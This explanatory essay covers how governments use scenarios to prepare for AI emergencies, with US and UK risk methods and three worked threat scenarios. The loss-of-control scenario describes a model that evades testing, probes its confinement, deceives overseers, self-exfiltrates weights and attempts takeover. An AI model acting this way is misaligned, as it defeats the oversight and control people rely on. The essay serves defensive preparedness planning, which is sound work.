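# Scenario-based planning for AI-related national security emergencies: how governments test detection, response and preparedness

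## What scenario-based preparedness planning is

Scenario-based preparedness planning is a way of finding out, before an emergency, whether a government could handle it. Analysts write a scenario, which is a plausible story of how a threat could unfold. They then work through it, asking what officials would know, who would make the decisions and what officials could do. Governments have long used the method for nuclear crises, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to emergencies that AI systems cause or make worse.

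*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI model that its developer has not yet released copies itself to rented computers at a cloud provider. The paper breaks the scenario down into smaller questions: who would detect the copying if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need, such as access to the cloud provider or the authority to order a shutdown. An analyst can look for the answers without forecasting whether any model will ever do this. If a question has no answer, the analyst has found a gap, meaning a government capability that the scenario requires and that is missing, too slow or assigned to nobody. "Capability" here means something a government is able to do in a crisis, although writers on AI also use the word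 for what a model can do.

The model in this case is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training takes a great deal of computing power, data and engineering, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, in some cases for far less than the training cost. If the model copied its weights against its operators' wishes and they could not reliably stop or correct it, this would be a loss of control.

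### The five-step procedure

A short procedure for AI threats comes from Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, who used it to examine the US federal government:

1. Name a threat to national security.
2. Describe a plausible scenario, including the details that would change how well the government could notice or handle the threat. These include what the AI system can do, the developer's safety culture and commercial pressures, public attitudes to AI, and how aware officials already are.
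3. List detection measures, the ways in which officials could learn that the threat exists and investigate it.
4. List response measures, which officials take after they recognise the threat, or prevention measures, which they take beforehand so that the emergency does not occur.
5. Identify the gaps in all of this.

For the model that copies itself, the third step might produce a call from a worried employee, an alarming test result and a legally required report from the company. The fifth step is to ask whether each would work, such as whether the employee knows whom to call and whether the duty to report covers what the company has seen. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that under the 2024 federal reporting rules, a developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test did not have to tell the government.

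Escalation, in which officials recognise information as threatening and pass it to people with the authority to act, is not a separate step in this list. Wasil and colleagues discuss it only when they look for gaps. A junior staffer may not know where to send a report. A senior official may not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security matter, and may drop the report. Someone who followed the five steps exactly could miss this kind of failure because detection and response might both look sound on paper, so escalation deserves a separate test.

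### Why the test is plausibility

Wasil and colleagues base their scenarios on five assumptions: AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research; dangerous abilities could arrive along with useful ones; the most powerful systems could act as agents with goals; abilities could grow faster than techniques for controlling them; and developers might be unable to determine what goals such agents have. They do not try to show how likely any of these is. Each assumption, if true, creates a risk to prepare for, though some of the threats would be much less likely if all five were false. They argue for preparing now because scientists may not agree about these matters until an emergency is dangerously close.

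They also concede that their own story of an AI takeover is quite unlikely to happen as told, but this does little to weaken the method, because even the most probable scenario rarely matches events in detail. Mengesha and colleagues point to the UK, where pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners had roughly the right kind of disaster in mind, but their preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which defined COVID-19. Forecasts for AI are worse because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced systems will arrive. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. A scenario is still useful under these conditions if it reveals something the government would need in many different crises.

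Plausibility is a weak test because almost any scenario can be made to seem plausible, and no government can prepare for all of them. Wasil and colleagues defend the assumptions by saying that many leading AI researchers find them plausible. Expert opinion is a reasonable way to rule out fantasy, but it doesn't help planners decide how to divide spending among threats. For that, they need a deliberate way to choose scenarios and another to compare the gaps.

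### From nuclear exercises to a national list of capabilities

In the early 1990s RAND, an American research organisation, used scenarios in this way in a study for the US Air Force on what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and policy institutes. The scenarios covered the break-up of control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and nuclear war in South Asia.

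Groups of 6 to 12 people played advisers to the president. They began on "The Day Of", when something critical changed in the nuclear situation, and moved on to "The Day After", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. They then went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and considered what policies would make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president. After working through the crisis, many participants concluded that policy should focus on preventing such situations. Millot and colleagues did not treat this as statistical evidence. They had picked the participants deliberately and wanted to learn which policies Washington would debate.

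RAND's exercises produced options for a president. The idea of a standing list of what agencies must be able to do came from capabilities-based planning, in which planners use a range of scenarios to identify general capabilities instead of writing a separate plan for each scenario. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began adopting this approach from the Department of Defense in 2004, according to *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning*, an article in the journal Homeland Security Affairs.

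The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, which Bea (2005) summarised for Congress in *The National Preparedness System*. In one, terrorists set off a ten-kiloton nuclear device in a large city and at least 450,000 people have to leave. In another, an influenza pandemic kills 87,000. A cyber attack on the financial system costs millions of dollars and injures nobody. The scenarios were meant to show the full range of needs that such events would create, not to forecast them. DHS used them to draw up the Universal Task List, a menu of some 1,600 tasks, and the Target Capabilities List, whose first version named 36 things that agencies should be able to do. The Heritage Foundation, in *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*, described the aim as a baseline of capabilities that cut across all 15 scenarios. The scenarios also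 became the basis of the national exercise programme.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. The exceptions were the influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. DHS focused on terrorism because it considered attacks with weapons of mass destruction the gravest threat, and the one that required capabilities the country mostly lacked. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this choice skewed the capability list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. The descriptions that Bea reproduces partly support this. The entry on criminal investigation puts special emphasis on antiterrorism, and the one on collecting information is about spotting signs of terrorist activity. Other entries, such as evacuation, emergency shelter and extra hospital capacity, would be useful in almost any disaster. The list mattered for funding because the federal government planned to make compliance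 with the new system a condition of its preparedness grants, for which Congress had appropriated about $3.6 billion in fiscal year 2005. Under some programmes, a federally funded exercise had to be about terrorism.

One of the three natural disasters in the set was a hurricane of the highest category striking a major city. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina severely damaged New Orleans, and *National Preparedness* (Reese and Stienstra, 2021) recounts that critics found both federal and state preparedness lacking. The scenarios were too new for Katrina to be a fair test of them. Still, a government can have the right scenario and be unprepared if nobody has closed the gaps it exposes.

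The set also became outdated. Mengesha and colleagues note that a fixed collection of scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed. Anyone assembling AI scenarios could repeat both mistakes. A set that only covers terrorists misusing a model would produce a list with few capabilities for dealing with a model that acts on its own, and a set that nobody revises will describe outdated models.

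### The US National Preparedness System

Congress responded to Hurricane Katrina with a 2006 law that required a national preparedness goal and a system for reaching it. President Obama set requirements for both in Presidential Policy Directive 8 of March 2011. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) organises the resulting National Preparedness System as a cycle. Officials assess risks, estimate what capabilities those risks require, build the capabilities, plan how to deliver them, check that they work, and review the whole process.

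FEMA divides preparedness into five mission areas. Prevention means stopping acts of terrorism, protection means guarding people and assets against the greatest threats, and mitigation means reducing losses from future disasters. Response means saving lives and meeting basic needs after a catastrophe, and recovery means restoring what the catastrophe damaged. FEMA lists 32 core capabilities across these areas, including firefighting, mass care and economic recovery.

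Under the national system's narrow definition, if a model escaped because of a design error and no terrorist was involved, the steps that might have stopped it would not count as prevention. Wasil and colleagues use the word in its ordinary, wider sense, for any measure that keeps the emergency from happening.

The part of the system closest to scenario planning is the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, or THIRA. In its national version FEMA works through three questions:

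- Which realistic threats and hazards would be hardest for the nation to manage?
- What impacts would they have if they occurred?
- What capabilities would the nation need to manage those impacts?

Planners then set a target for each capability and compare it with what exists. Reese and Stienstra give the example of a hurricane-prone community with enough transport to evacuate 20% of its population. If its target is higher, the difference is the gap. For the model that copied itself, a comparable target might be the maximum number of hours it should take officials to get a cloud provider to switch off the machines.

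FEMA's 2019 national assessment listed earthquakes, pandemics, biological attacks, improvised nuclear devices and space weather as the events that would strain the country most. It included cybersecurity, drones and electromagnetic pulses among emerging risks. Wasil and colleagues found no AI-related risk in the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's annual account of risks and gaps, and proposed adding AI to the system as a first step.

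The system they wanted to add it to is now changing. A March 2025 executive order, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), placed Directive 8 on a list of policies for review and set a 240-day deadline for a National Risk Register. It also directed a move away from all-hazards planning, in which officials prepare for the needs that disasters share, whatever their cause. The administration published a National Resilience Strategy in June 2026, according to IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026). In September, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as the strategic coordination of emergency services, according to Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (2026). A month later, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, released a strategy that gives all-hazards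 approaches lower priority. CISA also plans to help the White House develop the risk register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, so the register was evidently unfinished well after the 240-day deadline.

All-hazards planning provides some preparation for an AI emergency that nobody has identified in advance, because communications and hospital capacity are useful in most crises. If officials plan by specific risk instead, much of their preparation for AI depends on whether it is in the risk register.

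### How AI emergencies differ from storms and epidemics

Wasil compared AI emergencies with pandemics in an essay for the Georgetown Security Studies Review, *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. In both, the government needs early detection, a playbook (a written plan for who does what) and a clear chain of command. The United States set up a White House office for pandemics after COVID-19, which Wasil saw as a possible template for AI. While a pandemic office deals only with biological agents, an AI office would have to cover terrorists who use a model to build a weapon, a foreign state that deploys a model without safeguards, and a model that escapes its developer's control.

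AI emergencies also differ in who is likely to see the first evidence. The first signs that a model has become dangerous would probably appear inside the private company building it, and officials might hear of them late or not at all. By contrast, governments can watch a hurricane approach on their own satellites, and public hospitals see the first patients in an epidemic. Even when evidence about a model reaches officials, it may be hard to interpret, because scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models.

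Once someone has stolen a model's weights, or a company has published them, nobody can recall them. Pathogens can't be recalled either, but outbreaks can die out and vaccines can limit them, whereas a file doesn't weaken with time and is easy to copy again. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus mostly on prevention for stolen or published weights. In the case of the model on rented computers, an order to one cloud provider is enough only if that provider holds the only escaped copy.

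An AI emergency could also develop faster than officials can respond. Wasil and colleagues think the government might have only days or weeks for an effective response, and in their loss-of-control scenario a model far surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. These figures are judgements they built into the scenarios, not measurements. An earthquake gives less warning, but fire crews and hospitals know their jobs when one strikes. In an AI emergency, officials might spend the first days working out which agency is in charge. Wasil's essay describes how this could happen even when detection works perfectly. A government laboratory finds that a new model can help people develop weapons of mass destruction, but nobody has decided what the government will do next.

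## Choosing the threats and writing the scenarios

Governments mostly choose which threats to prepare for by ranking them on likelihood and impact, starting with those that score high on both. Specialists in planning under deep uncertainty prefer scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible, regardless of likelihood. The UK has ranked its risks for years and published much of its method, which COVID-19 severely tested.

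### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

The UK ranks risks in its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version called the National Risk Register. The 2026 register contains 87 single risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst version of the event they consider plausible, and place it on a grid of impact and likelihood. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers seven kinds of harm, including economic cost and damage to essential services. Likelihood runs from under 0.2% to over 25%. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register.

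A risk has to meet certain criteria before officials place it on the grid. A method guide for an earlier version of the assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required a credible possibility that the event would happen within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry one out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. They could leave out a risk if a likelier one would have similar effects, or if they had too little evidence to assess it.

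The two-year limit now applies only to malicious threats. Sam Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee recorded that officials had cut the horizon from five years to two in 2019. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register gave five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious risks. The 2026 guide keeps that division because malicious threats change faster. Mengesha and colleagues still criticised a general two-year horizon in August 2026, along with the 1-in-100,000 floor. An AI-enabled attack would presumably fall under the two-year limit, and a loss of control, which has no attacker, under the five-year one.

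AI capabilities can change a great deal in two years. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks frontier models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A two-year horizon is a bigger problem for planning the government's response, since a new law or a trained response team can take longer than that to put in place.

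The floor would not exclude AI either if officials accepted experts' estimates. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 10% or more over the next five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, some 2,000 times the floor. These estimates are opinions about events with almost no track record, and a $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, but the estimates would have to be too high by a very large factor for the floor to exclude these risks.

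The harder problem for a department is defending its figure. Hilton objected that using the floor requires a reasonably accurate estimate of likelihood, which nobody has for a new and uncertain risk, so officials end up excluding risks based on speculation. The alternative test of intent and ability helps with attacks but not with a model that escapes by itself, because there is no perpetrator to assess. Hilton also criticised the top of the impact scale. When he wrote, any event with more than 1,000 deaths scored 5, so a very large accident got the same score as a catastrophe a hundred times worse.

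The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, while acute risks are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. AI is also considered as a factor in acute risks, for example when officials assess how it makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

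That treatment suits slow changes in the labour market, but it is a poor fit for an escaped model, because an escape is sudden and somebody would have to respond within hours or days. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. But that register is separate from the assessment the government uses to plan for its most severe emergencies.

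There is still a good case for ranking risks. Money and staff are limited, and a planner who ignores likelihood may spend as much on a remote event as on next winter's floods. Published estimates also let outsiders find mistakes. Hilton could criticise the UK's pandemic planning because the register had printed its figures. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI planners both to trace the causal steps from a hazard to the harm and then to estimate how likely and how severe each path is. Besides ranking risks, UK officials choose scenarios that represent a wider range of risks and prepare for consequences that many emergencies share.

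### How a likely scenario misled the UK

The UK was right to put a pandemic at the top of its risk register before COVID-19, but its scenario for a new infectious disease was far too mild. In 2015 the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 additional deaths for an influenza pandemic, but only around 2,000 infections and 100 deaths for a new infectious disease. COVID-19 killed more than 100,000 people in the UK.

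Those numbers shaped what the government did. Hilton found that the focus on influenza had affected stockpiles, vaccine plans and overall strategy, and that the strategy mentioned possible school closures but did not discuss lockdowns. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the official inquiry's finding that nobody had held exercises on mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The government had written its influenza plan in 2011 and virtually abandoned it when the pandemic came.

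It isn't clear that ranking threats by likelihood was to blame. The civil servants Hilton spoke to thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence available then, but he pointed to academic papers from the time that warned other kinds of pandemic could kill millions. A better estimate would have helped, and so would a second scenario. NHS Providers (2024), in its summary of the inquiry's report, lists overreliance on a single scenario first among the flaws in risk assessment, and the inquiry told ministers to move away from single worst cases. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) acknowledges that the old worst case was based on influenza and reports that planning now includes all five routes of transmission.

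Hilton's evidence suggests that officials chose the influenza worst case partly by asking what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". This matters for anyone writing AI scenarios, because a scenario written that way assumes that the health service can cope and so can't test whether it would.

### Choosing for variety

Even the most likely scenario seldom happens as written, so planners can look for government capabilities that would help in many futures. To find them, they need scenarios that differ in ways that affect which capabilities would help. American financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already plan this way. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that officials who disagree about probabilities, or about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, may still agree on what to build.

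In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee similarly called for the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards general preparedness, after hearing how COVID-19 had caught the country unprepared. One witness, Tim Watson of the University of Warwick, thought it worth listing the bad things that could happen, but warned that planners who optimise for the list often damage general resilience.

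The main objection is that a set of scenarios without explicit weights still weights them implicitly. Suppose a planner writes eight cyber scenarios, four deliberate and four accidental, and then counts how many of the eight each government capability would help with. Accidents then have half the influence on the result, even if every official expects nine in ten serious incidents to be deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the set becomes the weighting, but they write that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

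Their own set is also skewed towards severe cases, because when several scenarios competed for one place, they chose the more severe. Jackson (2026) complains in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that thinking about AI already concentrates on the extremes of extinction and abundance. He expects many futures in between, with frequent AI accidents that are each well short of a national catastrophe but expensive in total. Always choosing the severe case would leave these futures out of the set.

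The objection is sound, but it doesn't make ranking the better method for AI. A planner can write the varied set of scenarios first, then count how many require each capability, once with every scenario weighted equally and once with scenarios weighted by how likely officials think they are. If a capability comes out near the top in both counts, officials can fund it without first agreeing on the probabilities. If it does so in only one, they at least know which forecast they are arguing about. Ranking is probably still the better place to start for floods, which have long records.

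### What a scenario has to state

Most of the story is still unwritten once the planner has chosen a threat. Wasil and colleagues add a fifth variable, how the threat unfolds, to the four in the second step of their procedure. The model that copies itself to rented computers shows why each one needs an answer on the page:

- What can the system do, what could the previous generation do, and how well does the developer understand the new one? If the escaped copy can earn money and rent more machines, officials may soon face many copies.
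- Who is the developer, and how does it behave? A company that fears losing its lead may investigate quietly for a fortnight before it calls anyone.
- How far has society come to depend on AI, and what does the public think of it? If hospitals run on the same model, switching it off will hurt patients.
- What does the government already know, and what powers does it have? Officials who have only ever heard about terrorists misusing AI may not recognise an escape as a security matter.
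- How would the threat unfold if nobody responded effectively? The writer should give the stages in order with rough times between them, so that planners can stop at each stage and ask what officials know by then and what they can still do.

These answers affect the result of the test, so it helps to change them one at a time. If the government copes when the company calls within an hour but fails when it calls after two weeks, the planner learns that what officials did later did not make up for the delay.

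### Sampling by axes

Writers tend to produce the scenarios they already worry about. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this by deciding how the scenarios must differ before collecting any. They use four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class they pick three axes with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations, and then look for a scenario to fit each combination.

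The axes depend on the class of threat. For loss of control, they are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. For concentration of power, they are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether that actor has the authority to use AI for it, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For biological threats, they are intent, authority and how concentrated access to the AI capability is.

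For cyber threats, the team classifies scenarios by intent, concentration and autonomy. A scenario is "intended" if someone is trying to cause the outcome, "concentrated" if few people have or deploy the capability, and "autonomous" if the AI takes the decisive step without a person's approval. The eight scenarios below illustrate these definitions but do not come from the team.

| Intended? | Access | Decisive step | Scenario |
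|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Concentrated | Autonomous | A foreign intelligence service sets its one secret model loose on a power grid, and the model picks its own targets. |
| Yes | Concentrated | Human-approved | The same service has its model prepare an attack on a payments system, and an officer gives the order to strike. |
| Yes | Diffuse | Autonomous | Criminal gangs in many countries release agents, built on a downloadable model, that break into hospitals and demand ransoms unaided. |
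| Yes | Diffuse | Human-approved | Thousands of unskilled criminals use a public model to write attack code, and each chooses a victim and launches it. |
| No | Concentrated | Autonomous | A developer's unreleased model, told to test the company's defences, strays outside its network and disables a cloud provider's login system. |
| No | Concentrated | Human-approved | An engineer at a security agency approves a defensive measure that its restricted model suggests, and it shuts down water treatment plants. |
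| No | Diffuse | Autonomous | Maintenance agents at hundreds of companies react to the same false alarm and take their own services offline. |
| No | Diffuse | Human-approved | Administrators at hundreds of companies accept the same faulty AI-written update, and their systems fail together. |

A planner working from a list of enemies would probably never write the bottom four rows, because they describe attacks that nobody intended. The rows put different demands on a government. In the fifth row, officials would get attribution (establishing who or what caused an incident) wrong if they assumed a hostile state was responsible and began to retaliate. If one organisation holds the model, officials can telephone it, but if thousands of people have it, officials need a way to warn the victims. Officials can try to deter or arrest a person who approves each strike, but neither works against an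 agent that is already running.

The method still depends on the planner's judgement, because someone has to choose the axes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses seven quite different axes (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order), and only intent appears under the same name in both schemes. None of the three cyber axes concerns speed, so a planner could fill the whole table with attacks that take weeks. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would divide the space differently, but argue that stating the choice lets readers see and challenge it.

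They don't seem to have filled every place either. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but they give the size of their set as 28 in one passage and 29 in another. In a small pilot, the number of government capabilities essential to a response varied about as much within a threat class as between classes. If that holds up in a larger study, a planner with time for only eight scenarios might do better to vary the conditions than to add more kinds of threat.

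### The UK's "AI Scenarios 2030"

The UK government has also produced AI scenarios without ranking them or estimating their likelihood. The Government Office for Science, headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, published five in June 2026 with help from the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It wants every department to use them as a common starting point.

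The method resembles sampling by axes but discards many more combinations. For the first set, in 2023, the office picked five factors that were important and highly uncertain, such as how fast AI would improve and who would have access to it. Taking two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update uses six factors: AI capability, distribution of access, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries.

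In two of the five worlds, AI progress slows. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, adoption is wide, openly available models matter more, and security measures are less effective. In two other worlds, progress continues until AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Augmented Growth has international standards, an economic boom, and people still involved in most decisions. In Transformation Economy, companies remove people from decision-making and much of the profit goes abroad. In the last world, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, developers neglect safety in a race, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

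The five scenarios describe what 2030 might be like, but none includes a particular event on a particular day that would force an official to choose. A minister who read them all would still not know whom to call when a model escapes. The office also deliberately left out any action by the UK government so that departments could test their own policies against each world, and it asks them to write more specific scenarios for their own areas. Mengesha and colleagues make the same criticism, though they allow that exploring possible worlds may be a necessary first step.

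Planners can combine the two kinds of scenario by taking the background from one of the worlds, including how widely people use AI and how much countries cooperate, and the event from a row of the cyber table. If the ransom-demanding agents appeared in Open Frontier, for example, an order to a single developer would achieve little because the model would already be on thousands of computers, whereas in Augmented Growth officials could call on international standards and foreign partners. In a first rough comparison, Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their scenarios could occur in at least two of the five worlds, although the set as a whole suited Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A department that expects slow progress could reasonably ask for more scenarios that fit that expectation.

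### Signs of a bad scenario

Planners can easily spot a set that favours one threat by counting how many scenarios have the same culprit or would begin with a call to the same agency. If most do, the capability list will lean the same way, as the American one did towards terrorism. Five scenarios in which different countries steal a model are, for most purposes, one scenario, even if their titles differ.

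Other scenarios never require a decision. "AI gradually erodes public trust" may be true and important, but it doesn't give anyone a choice to make by a particular time. Planners can check for this problem by trying to name the office that would make each choice in the scenario and when. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their own scenarios, about winning a race to advanced AI. None of the government capabilities they had rated was indispensable in it, and they suspected that either their list was missing something or emergency response could not solve the problem.

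Scenario writers can also decide the ending too early. If they have the model defeat every attempt to stop it, participants can only watch, and the exercise will not show whether a faster order would have worked. Wasil and colleagues avoid this by describing how the threat develops without an effective response, so participants can still change the outcome. The influenza plans had a milder form of this fault. According to NHS Providers, the inquiry found that planners concentrated on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread. This left little reason to practise the measures that might have slowed it.

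AI progress can also make a scenario obsolete within a year or two. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario assumed that chatbots and AI agents had more than 500 million active users. By late 2025, ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users, according to the Government Office for Science. That office wrote its first scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025 and replaced them in 2026. A higher user count may not change a scenario much, but an outdated assumption about what models can do or what the law requires could undermine the test. Mengesha and colleagues want planners to agree in advance on the conditions that would make them revise their scenarios. The simplest way to do that is to date each assumption and write down what observation would show it to be false.

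## Three scenarios worked through: loss of control, stolen model weights and biological misuse

Wasil and colleagues applied their procedure to three threats: a company that loses control of its own model, a foreign state that steals a model, and a public release that helps people make biological weapons. Each scenario has a last moment for effective action, the latest point at which someone could still prevent most of the harm. Even an accurate warning is of little use after that point. Wasil and colleagues don't use this term, but they describe events in enough detail for a reader to identify the moment in each scenario.

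### Loss of control: a company automates its research

The story begins at a leading AI company whose existing model has made its research two to three times faster. Early estimates suggest that a new model, still in development, speeds research up about tenfold. The company's leaders know that AI systems might start improving AI faster than people can follow, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, but their priority is to stay in the lead. Most employees expect to solve safety problems by trial and error, though a few are extremely worried. Some employees see a threat to national security but don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. National security officials have heard of intelligence explosions but prioritize China and people who misuse AI.

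Events then unfold roughly as follows:

1. The company puts the new model to work on much of its research, fearing that a less cautious rival will otherwise get there first.
2. Tests show that the model can tell when someone is testing it, that it can find flaws in the software confining it, and that it will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably. It mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and the testers do not think they could tell if it were pretending.
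3. The model suggests ways to make its own confinement more secure. They seem to work, but the scientists do not always understand why.
4. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause. The leaders refuse, saying they need the model's help to solve the safety problems before someone less careful builds an equally powerful one.
5. The company runs thousands of experiments. People either no longer review the model's suggestions or approve them without time to understand them.
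6. Within a few days to a few months the model far surpasses the best human scientists. It persuades executives to give it more computing power and a wider role, and eventually tries to take over.

The researchers who use the model every day and the staff who test it could be the first to know. They have alarming evidence by the second stage, and officials could get it by interviewing them regularly or running a staffed hotline.

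Wasil and colleagues say the best time to intervene is before the intelligence explosion, which here means before the fifth stage. The last chance probably comes soon afterwards. Somebody could physically switch the model off as long as it runs only on the company's machines. But by the sixth stage, the executives who would have to give the order trust the model, and earlier versions of it designed most of the controls meant to reveal a problem.

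Wasil and colleagues conclude that within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs, the government should halt development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Securing the weights is urgent because they can still be stolen after development stops. They expect the United States to nationalise this kind of AI development and seek an agreement with China over the following weeks to years.

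### Stolen weights: a foreign state and an insider

In the second story, the company has the same model but is more cautious. It plans to pause development for at least a few months while it works on safeguards. If that fails, it intends to ask the government to prevent anyone from developing models above a certain capability level.

The company has invested heavily in security. Only a moderate number of researchers and executives can access the weights, the company runs a programme to catch disloyal insiders, and outsiders occasionally test its defences. These measures are not enough to stop a state. Intelligence officials have held workshops with the AI companies and discussed closer cooperation, but they do not yet have a strong partnership.

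American intelligence agencies then pick up signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning to steal it. While the company and the government are still discussing how to respond, one of those states obtains the weights, probably with an insider's help. The state uses the model to build more powerful ones. Without proper safeguards, it may lose control as the company did in the first scenario; otherwise, it can use the model to attack other countries.

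The earliest warning could come from an analyst who reads the thieves' communications before the theft, or from someone who notices the same signs in public sources. Wasil and colleagues observe that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but that detecting it then is less useful. Until the weights leave the company, the government can lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt the attacker's hacking operations. Afterwards it would need the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy.

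The pause that the safety team wanted in the first scenario gives the thief more time in this one. That isn't a reason to continue development, since a company that never paused would have the same weights to steal, but a pause should begin with better security. Wasil and colleagues describe the developer's attitudes as the same in both scenarios, but don't explain why its leaders now choose the pause they refused before. A planner who reuses the scenario should decide what changed the leaders' minds, because the same thing might also have alerted the government.

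### Biological misuse: safeguards that fail after release

The third company wants to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. Its tests show that the model could help people develop biological weapons, and its engineers add safeguards to make it refuse to help. Some of its scientists warn that someone may get around these after release. Others think the safeguards are robust and expect an open model to help biological defence more than attack. The executives, who have long considered the security risks overblown, publish the weights. Within a few months, someone discovers a cheap way to remove the safeguards. People now need less expertise and money to develop a biological weapon, and the checks meant to catch them work less well.

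In this scenario, the worried scientists know of the danger before the release, and government experts learn of it soon after they do. The US AI Safety Institute has about 20 scientists studying such dangers, who work with about 50 in the UK, and national security officials have had several briefings. These officials accept that the threat is plausible, but few know how the government should intervene. Better detection would therefore achieve little, because officials need a decision they are ready to make and the power to enforce it.

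The last moment to act is the day the model is published, months before anyone removes its safeguards. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government could forbid publication of models that pose a credible threat to national security, or require developers to show beforehand that the risk is acceptably low.

### Why most of the work has to come first

In the stolen-weights and biological-misuse scenarios, nothing has visibly gone wrong on the last day when officials could still act. In the first, the company still holds the only copy of the weights, and in the second, the company is preparing a launch. To intervene then, officials need security standards and release rules that are already in force, because they can't cite any damage. They have somewhat more room to respond to a loss of control, but only while the model stays where its developer put it. RAND reached a similar conclusion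 about loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), whose recommendations to governments include protecting model weights.

Some of this pessimism about late action may reflect how little it has been studied. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little research on what to do once a system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing it, neutralising the threat and making institutions more resilient. Such plans might work against one escaped copy but are much less useful against a file that thousands of people have downloaded, although a government could still prepare hospitals and vaccines for the consequences.

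People can also pass the last moment without recognising it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set itself an early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as the point at which AI has plausibly made the company's progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) says the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

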